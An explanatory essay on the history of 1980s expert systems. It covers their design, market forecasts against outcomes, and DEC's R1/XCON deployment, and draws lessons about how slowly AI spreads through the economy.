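# What the slow diffusion of expert systems teaches about forecasting AI's economic impact

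## What was an expert system, and what does it mean for a technology to spread?

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow problem. Researchers at Stanford University started the field in the late 1960s with Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. In the 1980s expert systems became the first AI products that businesses bought. Several worked well. *An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982), a survey for NASA, reported that trials had validated MYCIN, a Stanford program for blood infections, as a "superior diagnostician and therapist". The computer maker DEC was saving millions of dollars a year with R1, later called XCON, which configured its customers' orders.

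According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, investors put large sums into startups selling expert system tools and services in the first half of the 1980s, and by the end of the decade the business was collapsing. Relational databases came out of university and industrial laboratories at about the same time as expert systems. Startups with close university ties sold both, and the inventors of both won Turing Awards, computing's highest prize, but relational databases went on to hold the records of most large companies. Wrong answers from the programs cannot be the only reason expert systems failed.

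### The parts of an expert system

An expert system has a knowledge base that holds the rules, a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, and an inference engine, sometimes called the interpreter, that applies the rules to the facts. Ordinary programs of the period mixed knowledge about the problem with instructions for using it in the same code, so changing one meant disturbing the other. In an expert system, a builder could, at least in principle, change what the system did by adding or deleting a rule.

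Suppose a factory wants a program that diagnoses faults in its pumps. One rule might read: IF the bearing is hot AND the oil level is normal, THEN the shaft is probably misaligned. A mechanic types in that the bearing is hot and the oil level is normal, and the program stores both facts in working memory. *A Knowledge-Based Expert Systems Primer and Catalog* (Hillyer, 1985) describes what happens next as a cycle of match, select and act.

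- **Match.** The engine compares the IF part of every rule with working memory. The misalignment rule fits. So does a cruder rule, which says that a hot bearing means old oil.
- **Select.** Two rules fit, so the engine needs a way to choose. A common method prefers the rule with the more specific conditions, and the misalignment rule, with two conditions against one, wins.
- **Act.** The engine carries out the THEN part and writes a new fact, "shaft probably misaligned", into working memory.

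The new fact may then trigger another rule, such as one that schedules a realignment for the next shutdown. The cycle repeats until no rule can add anything new.

This is forward chaining, which works from facts to conclusions. In backward chaining, the engine starts with a possible conclusion (the shaft is misaligned), finds the rule that would establish it, and turns that rule's conditions into questions for the mechanic. Hillyer notes that builders often chose backward chaining for diagnosis, where there are few possible answers, and forward chaining where there are many possible answers or where new data keep arriving.

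Specialists are often unsure, so many systems gave each rule a number for its strength and combined the numbers along the chain of rules. Hillyer remarks that even the methods based on formal mathematics seemed to need human tuning before the results looked reasonable. Most systems also kept a log of the rules they had applied and could print it in rough English, so a user who doubted the diagnosis could see how the program reached it.

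The pump program contains no model of a pump. If the fault is a cracked coupling and no rule mentions couplings, the program will wrongly diagnose a shaft problem or give no diagnosis. MYCIN likewise linked symptoms to diseases with no account of how a disease produces a symptom. Gevarter found that most systems were "fragile" at the edges of their competence, where even some of the best occasionally produced wrong answers.

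### Where the rules came from

Getting rules out of specialists and writing them into the program was a job in itself, which its practitioners called knowledge engineering. Interviewing a specialist and typing up the answers did not work because, as Hillyer explains, specialists do not seem to hold what they know as explicit rules they can recite. Knowledge engineers had to draw the rules out bit by bit, usually through mistakes.

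Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, drew a procedure from several projects, including one of their own at Xerox. The knowledge engineer first collects five to ten real cases and watches a specialist solve them, because what people do differs from what they say they do. The engineer writes down the apparent method in a half-formal language, then works the cases by hand, following the notes exactly as written. The specialist soon spots missing steps. In the pump example, the engineer might apply the misalignment rule to a pump that had restarted an hour earlier, and the mechanic would object that bearings always run hot after a restart. The engineer would then add a third condition to the rule. The mechanic had not mentioned restarts in the interview because the point seemed too obvious.

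The team builds a prototype only after several such rounds, and Bobrow and colleagues advise expecting to throw away nearly all of its code. The team runs test cases through the prototype, traces each error back along the chain of rules, and asks the specialist what to change. It then brings in friendly users, often rebuilds the system once or twice, and arranges for somebody to maintain the rules for as long as the system is in use.

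It helps to consult more than one specialist early. The oil-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor, a program to read the tilt of underground rock from measurements in boreholes. Late in the project, its developers learned that the specialist who had supplied the original rules worked very differently from others in the field.

Early expert systems took 20 to 50 person-years to build, according to Gevarter. That figure was falling towards five, but training an engineer or computer scientist as a knowledge engineer took another year or two. Gevarter called building the knowledge base the key bottleneck. Although the rules were separate from the engine, adding rules later was also difficult. Hillyer warns that a new rule can disrupt old ones when many rules depend on one another.

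Gevarter also listed seven stages in an expert system's development, which the MIT researcher Randall Davis had presented in 1981. They ran from design and a version good enough for a conference paper, through formal tests of performance and then of user acceptance, to extended trial use, maintenance plans and release. No system had yet completed all seven, but Gevarter counted four in the same survey that were routinely solving difficult problems. A program could therefore be in routine use before anyone had planned its maintenance or formally tested whether its users accepted it.

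### Capability, product, adoption and deep use

Forecasts of what a technology will do to the economy tend to run four different things together. The pump program can keep them apart.

A *capability* is something a program can do in a test. The pump program has a capability if it agrees with the best mechanic on twenty past breakdowns. A *product* is something a mechanic can use on a night shift, which requires much more. Bobrow and colleagues report that in Schlumberger's working Dipmeter Advisor, the rules and inference engine took up about 30% of the memory and the user interface took up 42%. The first version, ready for testing in 1980, was so slow that it held up the people it was meant to help. Schlumberger finished a new version in 1983.

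*Adoption* means that a firm or person starts to use the product. *Deep use* means that they do enough of their work with it, and have changed enough of the surrounding routine, for output to change as well. The gap between adoption and deep use is easy to underestimate. If 30% of factories adopt the pump program, use it for one repair in ten, and cut the time for those repairs by a fifth, total repair time across the industry falls by 0.6%. A survey that measured only whether factories used the program would show 30%.

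Current arguments about AI draw the same distinctions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank talk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation, which covers the slower changes to organisations and rules. He and Sayash Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI. The uses included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year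 before.

These examples are from 2025 and were chosen to support a thesis. But Anthropic (2025), which sells AI models and so has the opposite commercial interest, found a somewhat similar pattern. It reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, double the share two years earlier, and called the speed unprecedented. It also found that early use was concentrated in a few regions and a small number of tasks. A technology can thus reach many workers while its use remains shallow.

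### The adoption curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology over time, both to more users and into more of each user's work. It usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as fewer potential users remain. Economists have long described this pattern with the logistic curve. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted one to the spread of hybrid seed corn in each American state and in smaller farming districts, and summarized the differences between places with three numbers: when adoption began, how steeply it rose and where it stopped.

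The curve is

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(-b(t - t0)))

where A(t) is the level of adoption at time t, K is the ceiling that adoption finally approaches, t0 is the midpoint, the date at which adoption reaches half of K and grows fastest, and b sets the steepness. With time in years, b is a rate per year. The letter e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

The usual measure of speed is the time adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90% of K. Adoption reaches 10% when e^(-b(t - t0)) equals 9, at t = t0 - ln(9)/b. It reaches 90% when the same term equals 1/9, at t = t0 + ln(9)/b. The climb therefore takes 2 ln(9)/b, or about 4.39/b years. If b is 0.4, that is about 11 years.

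Grübler (1996), in *Time for a Change*, measured this interval for many technologies. The table gives four American cases and the b each implies.

| Process in the United States | Years from 10% to 90% | Implied b |
|---|---|---|
| Cars replacing horses | 12 | 0.37 |
| Growth of the canal network | 31 | 0.14 |
| Growth of the railway network | 55 | 0.08 |
| Growth of surfaced roads | 64 | 0.07 |

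Across 265 cases of technological, economic and social change, the average diffusion time was 41 years. The statistical spread was about as large as the average, and the most common values were between 15 and 30 years. Grübler suspects that cars replaced horses so quickly because both last ten to twelve years, so owners were due to replace their horses anyway. Changes that need new infrastructure or new forms of organisation take longer.

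The curve is useful, but it can mislead a forecaster in a few ways. The worst is that early data reveal almost nothing about the ceiling. Suppose two technologies both have b at 0.4. One is heading for 100% of firms, with its midpoint in year 20, and the other for only 10%, with its midpoint a little under six years earlier. In year 5 the first has reached 0.25% of firms and the second 0.24%, a difference no survey could detect. By year 25 the first has reached 88% and the second just under 10%. A forecaster who sees a young technology double every couple of years and assumes a high ceiling is guessing the most important number.

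The logistic curve also never turns down, and it has no term for a firm that tries a product and drops it. It describes technologies that succeeded, whereas Grübler says a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of non-starters. A large part of explaining the history of expert systems is explaining why firms abandoned them.

A smaller problem is that the "duration" of a technology's spread depends on where measurement starts and stops. *The 'b's' Knees* (Levinson, 2026) shows that the dates dividing slow growth from fast are conventions and don't follow from the mathematics. The curve that took 11 years to go from 10% to 90% takes 8.7 years to go from 15% to 85%. Two forecasters may therefore seem to disagree about speed when they have only chosen different ranges.

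### Why the speed of adoption matters to AI forecasts

In AI forecasting, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, especially by speeding up AI research.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect, so forecasting when it will arrive requires a date for the capability and an assumption about how long deep use takes to follow. The assumption can affect the forecast more than the capability date does. Suppose AI able to do most office work arrives in 2030 and does 1% of its eventual work that year. Getting from 1% to half the final level takes about 4.6/b years, so AI would reach the halfway point in 2041 or 2042 if b is 0.4, and in 2032 if b is 2, which is faster than anything in the table. Two forecasters who agree on every technical question could therefore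 still differ by about a decade.

It is disputed whether past values of b apply to AI at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes two positions. The first is that regulation, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure delay adoption however capable the systems are. The second is that sufficiently capable systems could adapt themselves to each organisation and remove the obstacles to their own adoption, which no earlier technology could do. The review finds the present figures ambiguous. Uptake is unusually fast but aggregate economic effects have not appeared, which could mean that integration is slow or only that it is at an early stage.

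Some models vary the speed of adoption. In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), AI adoption follows a logistic path, and faster adoption brings the gains sooner but concentrates the displacement in a shorter time. Instant adoption is only a limiting case in this model, and some slower path is better when the technology's gains are small enough relative to the costs of adjustment.

Takeoff depends less on wide adoption. An AI company that uses its own models to speed up its research is a single adopter with skilled staff and strong reasons to reorganise, and it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or insurers to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor still reject a fast takeoff because they think many bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. The strength of this argument depends on what the research needs from elsewhere,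 such as chips, electricity or physical experiments. Slow diffusion through the wider economy is therefore strong evidence against early dates for transformative AI, but it is evidence against a fast takeoff only to the extent that takeoff relies on things an AI company cannot supply for itself.

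## What was forecast for expert systems, and how far did they spread?

Forecasters in the 1980s expected expert systems to become a business worth billions of dollars by the early 1990s, but sales reached a few hundred million. Their forecasts of how many systems companies would build were much more accurate. Sales fell short even so because most of the systems that spread were small and cheap, and because companies paid outsiders far less than expected to turn expert system software into usable systems.

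### What the forecasters wrote

The market research firm International Resource Development expected revenue from all AI hardware, software and services to rise from $70 million in 1983 to $8 billion within ten years. *IRD Report* (Laws, 1983) relayed the forecast to an online discussion group.

Tim Johnson of Ovum, a London research firm, made a more careful forecast in *The Commercial Application of Expert Systems Technology*, written in 1984. He listed over 180 projects in the United States and Britain and judged that perhaps 20 were in routine use, nearly all of them small. He thought the supply of knowledge engineers would limit growth, so he based his forecast on it. The United States had about 200 of them at the start of 1982 and 700 in 1984, a major system typically took three years to build, and some projects would fail. He concluded that American companies would complete only five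 major systems in 1984, and that by 1988 they would have built more than 1,000 small systems and barely 200 major ones.

Johnson's revenue forecast for the two countries rose from $72 million in 1984 to about $2.3 billion in 1990, at 1984 prices. Two-thirds of the 1990 figure was for computers to run the finished systems. He considered this fairly conservative, but said that if the big projects in oil, finance and defence did not begin to deliver in 1984–86, it would be time to call the hopes unrealistic. He also suspected that teaching people to use the technique, and adapting it to them, "threatens to be the narrowest bottleneck of all".

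In *Information Services Markets* (1985), the American market research firm INPUT forecast that sales of AI software and services would grow from $65 million in 1984 to $885 million in 1990. More than half of the 1990 total was for professional services, meaning people hired to build and install systems. INPUT also listed obstacles: customers did not understand what AI was, knowledge engineers were scarce, and software and a workstation for one user could cost $110,000.

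Expectations peaked soon afterwards. Phillips (1999), in an MIT thesis on the industry titled *If It Works, It's Not AI*, reports that 1986 forecasts for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion (the magazine Financial World) to $12 billion (the consultancy Arthur D. Little). Sales of expert systems alone were $74 million in 1985, and forecasters expected them to reach $800 million by 1990.

By October 1987 there was open disagreement about expert systems. Butler Cox's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a report by a London consultancy to its corporate members, gathered estimates of what companies had spent on them in 1986. The estimates ranged from $400 million to $1 billion for the United States and from $80 million to $160 million for Europe, but the analysts agreed that European spending would grow fivefold to tenfold by 1992. Butler Cox noted that New Scientist had reported in December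 1986 that the bubble had burst and that the head of Britain's AI programme had lowered his forecast, but it told its members that the "window of opportunity" was open.

A year later, after the leading American vendors had all made losses and cut staff, Johnson, Hewett and colleagues at Ovum (1988) returned to the subject in *Expert systems—the second wave*. They expected growth of over 30% a year well into the 1990s, as vendors moved to ordinary computers and more modest products.

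The most enthusiastic account, *The rise of the expert company* (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, 1988), described firms that were already profiting from the technology. Feigenbaum had led the work on Dendral and co-founded three companies in the field. A reviewer in the *Knowledge Engineering Review* welcomed dozens of installed systems that covered their costs, but the journal also printed the verdict "disappointing stuff" and a complaint that nobody had explained why so many systems remained "fascinating demonstrators".

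The book had a chapter on the chemical company Du Pont. Feigenbaum later recalled, in the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018), that Du Pont's AI director had bought the cheapest software for personal computers and taught the company's chemists to be their own knowledge engineers. In the late 1980s, Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that Du Pont had 200 systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990. IBM had 50 and expected the number to double each year.

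### The government bets and McDermott's warning

Government budgets also implied forecasts. In October 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a joint effort of government, industry and universities to build computers for the 1990s around logical inference. Feigenbaum presented it to Americans as an economic threat and called for a national response on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain started the Alvey programme, the European Community started ESPRIT, and in 1983 the American defence research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative. Butler Cox estimated that several billion dollars had gone into research, development and projects in Europe alone by 1987.

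According to Communications of the ACM, the planners of DARPA's programme assumed that existing methods for expert systems, vision and language would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. One of the planned tests was a self-driving military vehicle.

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Yale professor Drew McDermott warned that expectations for AI were so high that they "will eventually result in disaster". In his worst case for the next five years, autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project would go nowhere, every startup would fail, large companies would lose interest, research funding would disappear, and everyone would rename their projects.

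He was right about the programmes. DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing money towards numerical work. Phillips reports that the Fifth Generation missed many of its goals. The writers she surveyed blamed excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of laboratory, and researchers' lack of enthusiasm.

He was less accurate about everyone else. The main evidence is *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which the US Commerce Department prepared for Congress with figures for 1993. It found that the federal government was still spending about $150 million a year on AI research, and that 70–80% of the 500 largest American companies were using AI to some degree. The armed forces had also used an AI scheduling program called DART to move troops and supplies to Saudi Arabia in 1990, which reportedly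 repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. That claim is generous and comes from a report that argued for more funding, but DART's use does show that the military was still a customer.

In 1983 Douglas Lenat, who wanted to give computers the common-sense knowledge that expert systems lacked, asked several researchers how many rules that would take. Allen Newell reasoned from the speed of human memory, Marvin Minsky from the number of words in a dictionary and Alan Kay from encyclopedia articles. All of them arrived at about a million. Lenat told the 2018 museum meeting that all the estimates had been too low by a factor of ten. By then his company had entered about 25 million rules and spent about $200 million.

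### Forecast against outcome

No single data series covers the whole period, so this comparison combines several sources. Phillips puts actual AI revenue at about $400 million around 1990. The Commerce Department has figures for 1993. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, the January 1990 issue of the trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies, covers the tool vendors. Its editor, Paul Harmon, described his method as "less than scientific". He asked vendors for their sales, phoned people, and adjusted the numbers until they were roughly consistent.

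| Forecast | What it predicted | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, 1983 | $8 billion for all AI by 1993 | About $900 million worldwide in 1993 |
| Johnson, 1984 | Over 1,000 small and barely 200 major US systems by 1988 | Several thousand small and several hundred larger ones by January 1990 |
| Johnson, 1984 | $66 million for development tools in 1990, US and UK, 1984 prices | $80.5 million in 1989, US only, about $67 million at 1984 prices |
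| INPUT, 1985 | $496 million for AI professional services in 1990 | Roughly $45 million for expert system consulting in 1989, US only |
| Phillips, citing 1986 forecasts | $2–12 billion for all AI in 1990 | About $400 million |
| Phillips, citing 1986 forecasts | $800 million for expert systems in 1990 | About $350 million in North America in 1993, in-house work included |
| Butler Cox, 1987 | Growth in Europe that implies $400 million to $1.6 billion by 1992 | About $300 million for all AI outside North America in 1993 |
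| Johnson and colleagues, 1988 | Over 30% growth a year well into the 1990s | All AI vendors' revenue a little more than doubled from 1988 to 1993, or about 15% a year |

The definitions differ from row to row, and some forecasts include hardware that the outcomes may leave out. These differences could explain a factor of two, but not a factor of nine.

Johnson's forecast for development tools, the software with which customers build their own systems, was almost exact, but forecasts for building systems to order were far too high. Johnson forecast $460 million for these contracts, and INPUT's forecast for professional services was similar. Yet Cutter Information Corp. put the tool vendors' consulting income at $24 million in 1989 and added perhaps $20 million for ordinary software houses. This estimate is shaky because it leaves out some specialist military work, but even doubled it would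 be less than a fifth of either forecast.

Companies also built some expert systems themselves. The Commerce Department valued this in-house development at $171 million in 1993, nearly half the North American total of $350 million. In-house development and consulting together still came to less than half of what INPUT had expected to see three years earlier. Customers bought roughly the predicted quantity of tools, but most of the much larger spending predicted for turning them into working systems did not occur.

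Hardware forecasts failed because ordinary computers became fast enough to run finished expert systems. Johnson had expected a market of nearly $700 million for special-purpose machines to do this, but it never appeared.

Falling prices also account for part of the gap. Feigenbaum recalled that his company Teknowledge was selling a tool for about $20,000 when a Berkeley publisher brought out a program for personal computers that did the same thing for $99. VP-Expert, which listed at $249, had sold some 60,000 copies by the end of 1989, many of them to schools. A price collapse of this kind lowers revenue while it raises the number of people who can try the product, so revenue is a poor measure of diffusion. (It also means that a count of tools sold is a poor measure of systems in use.)

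Forecasting was difficult even a year ahead. At the start of 1989, Cutter's newsletter predicted that vendors would sell 7,000 mid-priced tools and 400 mainframe tools that year. They sold about 4,500 and about 237. Both totals were more than a third below the forecasts, even though the forecasters talked to the vendors every month.

### Counting the systems

The number of working systems did grow quickly. Johnson had put it at about 20 in 1984, and Buchanan's *Expert systems: working systems and the research literature* (1986) listed about sixty in field tests or routine use. Among the hundred largest American insurers, the number with an operational system rose from 2 in 1986 to 22 in 1987, according to a Coopers & Lybrand study that Butler Cox reprinted.

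Such counts could be unreliable, including Butler Cox's own. Its suppliers claimed 4,400 applications, but two of them accounted for 3,500. Of the 104 member organisations that answered its questionnaire, 13% had a system in operation and another 62% were experimenting, running pilots or still building one.

The best evidence for Britain comes from *Expert systems in UK business*, for which D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins visited about fifteen organisations that they chose because they expected them to have interesting experience. The most advanced had 8 to 12 operational applications and were all either suppliers or giant corporations. The next group had 2 to 5, mostly built by tiny teams. Some well-known organisations had yet to deliver a system. Since the sample favoured the leaders, ordinary British companies must have had fewer. But there was also a bias in the opposite direction, because companies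 became more secretive the closer a project came to giving them a competitive advantage, so the visitors heard mostly about the simplest applications.

"In use" could also mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (White, 1989) reported INPUT's telephone interviews with 40 hands-on users, mostly in finance. About 43% of their applications were in production, but White found more "testing" in production than full production. In 95% of the sample no end-user built or changed a system, and White called end-user development a "fiction". Du Pont's chemists were therefore unusual, and a forecast that treated them as typical of other firms would have been wrong.

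By January 1990 Cutter's newsletter reported several hundred mid-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones, such as help desks and equipment troubleshooters. This is the highest credible count of the period. The newsletter's readers managed and developed expert systems, so its count may be inflated, though the editor said his past estimates had usually turned out only a little high.

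Academic counts are lower. Eom (1996), in *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, searched thirteen years of publications and found records of 440 systems in use, with 97% of the papers dating from 1986 or later. Du Pont alone said it had 200, so the true total was probably much higher. The sample also favors successes, because people publish systems that work, and a system that a company shelved in its second year is still recorded as operational. Durkin (1996), in *Expert systems: a view of the field*, argued from a survey that reports of decline were "greatly exaggerated" and that growth was impressive. The survey is good evidence that developers were still building systems but weaker evidence about use, because a cumulative count doesn't fall when firms abandon old systems, as Grandon Gill found they had when he went back to the early ones.

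### Rules without the name

Some expert systems dropped out of the counts because people stopped calling them expert systems. In 1988 Johnson and his colleagues rejected the sceptics' view that ordinary programming tools would absorb the technique as a minor extra, but that view turned out to be a good forecast. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins had already met programmers who put rules inside other software and saw no reason to tell their customers. "It is only another software technique", the programmers said. Cutter's newsletter predicted in 1990 that the term "expert systems" was about to disappear, and by 1993 the Commerce Department found that AI had partly "lost identity as a distinct product".

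The history of one vendor, Neuron Data, shows how this happened. It started in 1985 with a rule tool that ran on a Macintosh and cost roughly $2,500. It went public in 2000, and a German company called Brokat bought it, then sold the technology to Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO credit scores used by American lenders. Alain Rappaport, a founder of Neuron Data, told the museum meeting that he thought people at Fair Isaac were still using the product, or at least its principles. He also recalled that FinCEN, the US Treasury's money-laundering unit, had built a system with the tool and reported a return of over a billion dollars. He was speaking from memory and had no figures with him. He also said that programmers now build small expert systems without knowing it, which is hard to dispute, since anyone can write if-then rules.

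This argument can justify almost any total. KMWorld's *Artificial intelligence past and future* cites a 2002 market study that put worldwide AI sales at $11.9 billion, thirteen times the Commerce Department's figure for 1993. The study counted decision support systems, neural networks and software agents along with expert systems. A forecaster from 1986 could use that total to claim that the forecast was wrong only about timing.

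### Slow, partial or renamed?

Expert systems spread quickly, at least among large firms, but the amount of work each firm did with them stayed low. By 1993, twelve years after XCON went into service, most of the largest American companies were using some form of AI, and expert systems were its biggest commercial branch. The average technology Grübler studied took 41 years to spread. Use of expert systems did not climb towards the forecast level later, since the AI boom of the 2010s came from neural networks and owed little to hand-written rules. The evidence therefore does not support the view that the 1980s forecasts were right about eventual use and wrong only about the date.

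The technique behind expert systems did spread under other names. Rules are still used in credit scoring, fraud detection and ordinary business software, and any revenue count that leaves them out is too low. But forecasters expected companies to put their specialists' judgement into programs across most of their operations, and to pay billions for it. That is a different prediction from programmers having a convenient way to write business rules.

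Partial diffusion is therefore the best description. Expert systems quickly reached many large companies but remained confined to a limited set of narrow jobs. The forecasters' worst mistake was overestimating how widely the systems would eventually be used. Their estimates of the number of systems held up. Johnson's, at least, did so because he had tied it to the supply of people who could do the work.

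## What did it take to put one successful expert system to work?

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used R1, which its staff called XCON, daily through most of the 1980s, and the people who built and maintained the program recorded how much work it required. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who is not related to the Drew McDermott who gave the 1984 warning, wrote R1.

Digital let customers combine parts more or less as they liked, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. A typical machine had about 90 components, and orders often left out something the machine needed to work. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams showing the assembly technicians where every part went. Digital had tried several times to automate this work with conventional programs and failed each time.

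### Building R1

In December 1978 McDermott and a colleague offered to write an expert system for the task. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that the manager in charge wanted to believe them, but not enough to provide any money. They offered to write a prototype first, and the university paid for it.

McDermott had a good start. An engineer at Digital had already divided the task into smaller steps, two manuals covered much of the detail, and Carnegie Mellon had its own rule language, OPS, ready to use. He wrote about 250 rules in roughly three person-months. In April 1979 he demonstrated the program to about 60 people at Digital. It configured simple orders correctly but made many mistakes on complex ones.

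McDermott guessed that the prototype had about half the knowledge it needed. After some discussion, he committed to having it configure at least 75% of orders correctly by the end of September. He gave R1 orders to configure, showed the results to Digital's specialists and turned their criticisms into rules. One complaint often yielded several rules, because it reminded the specialist of related cases. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, and by then R1 had about 750 rules. To his surprise, it had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

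(Other counts of the rules are in circulation. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives 772, of which 480 dealt with configuration itself and the rest did general work that those 480 relied on.)

In October and November 1979 Digital tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the output and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. If every mistake fell in a different order, R1 got 38 of the 50 right, or 76%, almost exactly what McDermott had promised. But ten of the mistakes concerned finer details than the human editors worked out. Counting only the other two, R1 got at least 48 right. The experts thought it would probably do better than people, because people's attention lapses.

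McDermott puts the effort up to this point at less than a person-year. Gevarter's figure for early expert systems was 20 to 50 person-years, so R1 took extremely little labor to build. This was partly luck, because the project nearly started with Digital's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. McDermott thought that Digital would probably never have adopted R1 if he had started there.

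### The first year in the plants

During 1979, almost everyone at Digital worried about whether R1 could do the task, and few thought about how it would fit into the work of a factory.

R1 needed eight to ten facts about each of 420 components, and no single source at Digital had them all. Much of the information was not machine-readable. Collecting it took about three person-months, as long as writing the prototype.

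Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980, in a way that disturbed the plant as little as possible. The technical editor who had configured these computers now supervised R1, checking each diagram and passing the correct ones to the technicians. An engineer fixed errors in the component data, and McDermott visited monthly to fix errors in the rules.

Later that year Digital gave the supervisors a form for reporting problems. From May to December they filed reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups:

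- a wrong component description in the data;
- a wrong rule;
- a missing rule;
- a mistake in the order as someone had typed it in;
- a mistake by the person reporting, where R1 had been right.

Many people at Digital were disturbed by this, because after the validation test they had expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly before long. But only the first three causes were faults in R1 or its data. They accounted for three-fifths of the 40%, or 24% of orders, and the 12 mistakes in 50 test orders also implied an error rate of at most 24%. This comparison is rough, since R1 was by then handling more complex orders, and supervisors may have missed some errors. Still, the test seems to have predicted performance in the plant quite well, and Digital's staff had read too much into it. Better rules could not fix the other two causes, which produced about 16 reports for every hundred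 orders. To fix those, Digital had to change how people entered orders and improve their understanding of the program.

In July 1980, a manager at the plant complained that R1 was less helpful than it might be because it added missing components to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, since this was one of the main reasons for building it. But when an order was incomplete, the plant assembled what it could from the parts listed while someone asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. R1's diagrams showed a machine the customer had not yet agreed to buy. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the technicians could not use R1's output for them.

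The repair made R1 configure an incomplete order twice, once with the missing parts and once without the components that depended on them. This took less than a person-month and about 50 rules. The hard part was finding out that the plant needed it. Nobody did until R1 had been in use for six months, although specialists had by then reviewed its work in detail. They had checked whether the configurations were correct and had no reason to ask what the plant did with an order while waiting for the customer to reply.

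The plant also wanted R1 to follow special guidelines for customers who bought many nearly identical machines, and the plan to move R1 into sales offices meant it had to lay out cabinets in a real room. Until then it had put everything in a straight line, as if the room were indefinitely long. Of the roughly 350 rules R1 gained between June and December 1980, only about 100 filled gaps revealed by the problem reports. The other 250 gave it new abilities.

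It also became slow. At validation, an average order took 2.5 minutes of computer time. Larger orders raised this to 4 minutes, the second pass for incomplete orders raised it to 5, and moving the system to one of Digital's own VAX computers raised it to 15. Digital wanted less than 2 minutes, so the designer of the OPS language had to rewrite the software that ran the rules.

Meanwhile Digital set up a group to take R1 over from the university. The company took several months to decide what the group should do, where it belonged and who should run it. The plan was for 12 people: a manager, three to collect component data, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to work out how the plants, engineers and sales staff would access the program. The five rule-writers each needed about three months to become proficient in OPS. Their training took about 15 person-months in total, more than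 McDermott had needed to bring R1 to the standard of a human editor.

McDermott says that technical questions about AI took less of the effort than explaining to a growing circle of people why the method suited the task and why they had to think differently about programming. He believed that R1 survived partly because it made no enemies. Few people were involved at first, and its spokesmen at Digital worked hard to keep expectations low. He still worried that its supporters thought of it as a program that could one day be finished and free of bugs, when it would go on making occasional mistakes as a human expert does. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95–98%, so it still made mistakes on a few orders in every hundred.

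### Maintaining the rules

McDermott's account ends in 1981, with Digital's group ready to work alone. Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, gives a less cheerful account of the handover in *R1 And Beyond*. Most of the group were engineers without expertise in AI, and he says they were "at a severe disadvantage". They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves.

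| Date | Rules | State of the system |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype for simple orders on one VAX model |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Ready for validation |
| June 1980 | About 500 | Rewritten in a newer version of OPS |
| December 1980 | About 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States, and some other machines |
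| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

The drop in 1980 came from a rewrite that took four person-months. Adding rules one complaint at a time had left R1 with many special cases where a single general rule would do, and replacing them with general rules removed about 150 rules. Most of the remaining reduction came from dropping some 100 tests that proved unnecessary. McDermott expected that R1 would need to be rewritten again. In 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to change that Digital had developed a new rule language, RIME, and was writing a successor in it.

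In 1981 McDermott reported that large new abilities could be added with virtually no change to existing rules. This was one of the main selling points of expert systems, and it was true of R1 at 850 rules. Once R1 had several thousand rules, Hillyer's warning that new rules can disrupt old ones was more accurate.

The rules kept changing mainly because Digital's products did. Every new option had to go into the component data, and often into the rules as well. If half of 6,200 rules changed in a year, Digital's staff revised about 3,100, four times as many as the whole system had when it passed validation in 1979. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that a system without updates would quickly become obsolete.

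He also describes the training that Digital introduced to avoid repeating the experience. Students took a fourteen-week course in AI, then spent nine months as apprentices, building expert systems at a university or in one of Digital's AI groups. McDermott had thought three months of practice in OPS would be enough, but preparation now took a year. The aim was only to train people to support the company's systems, not to produce researchers.

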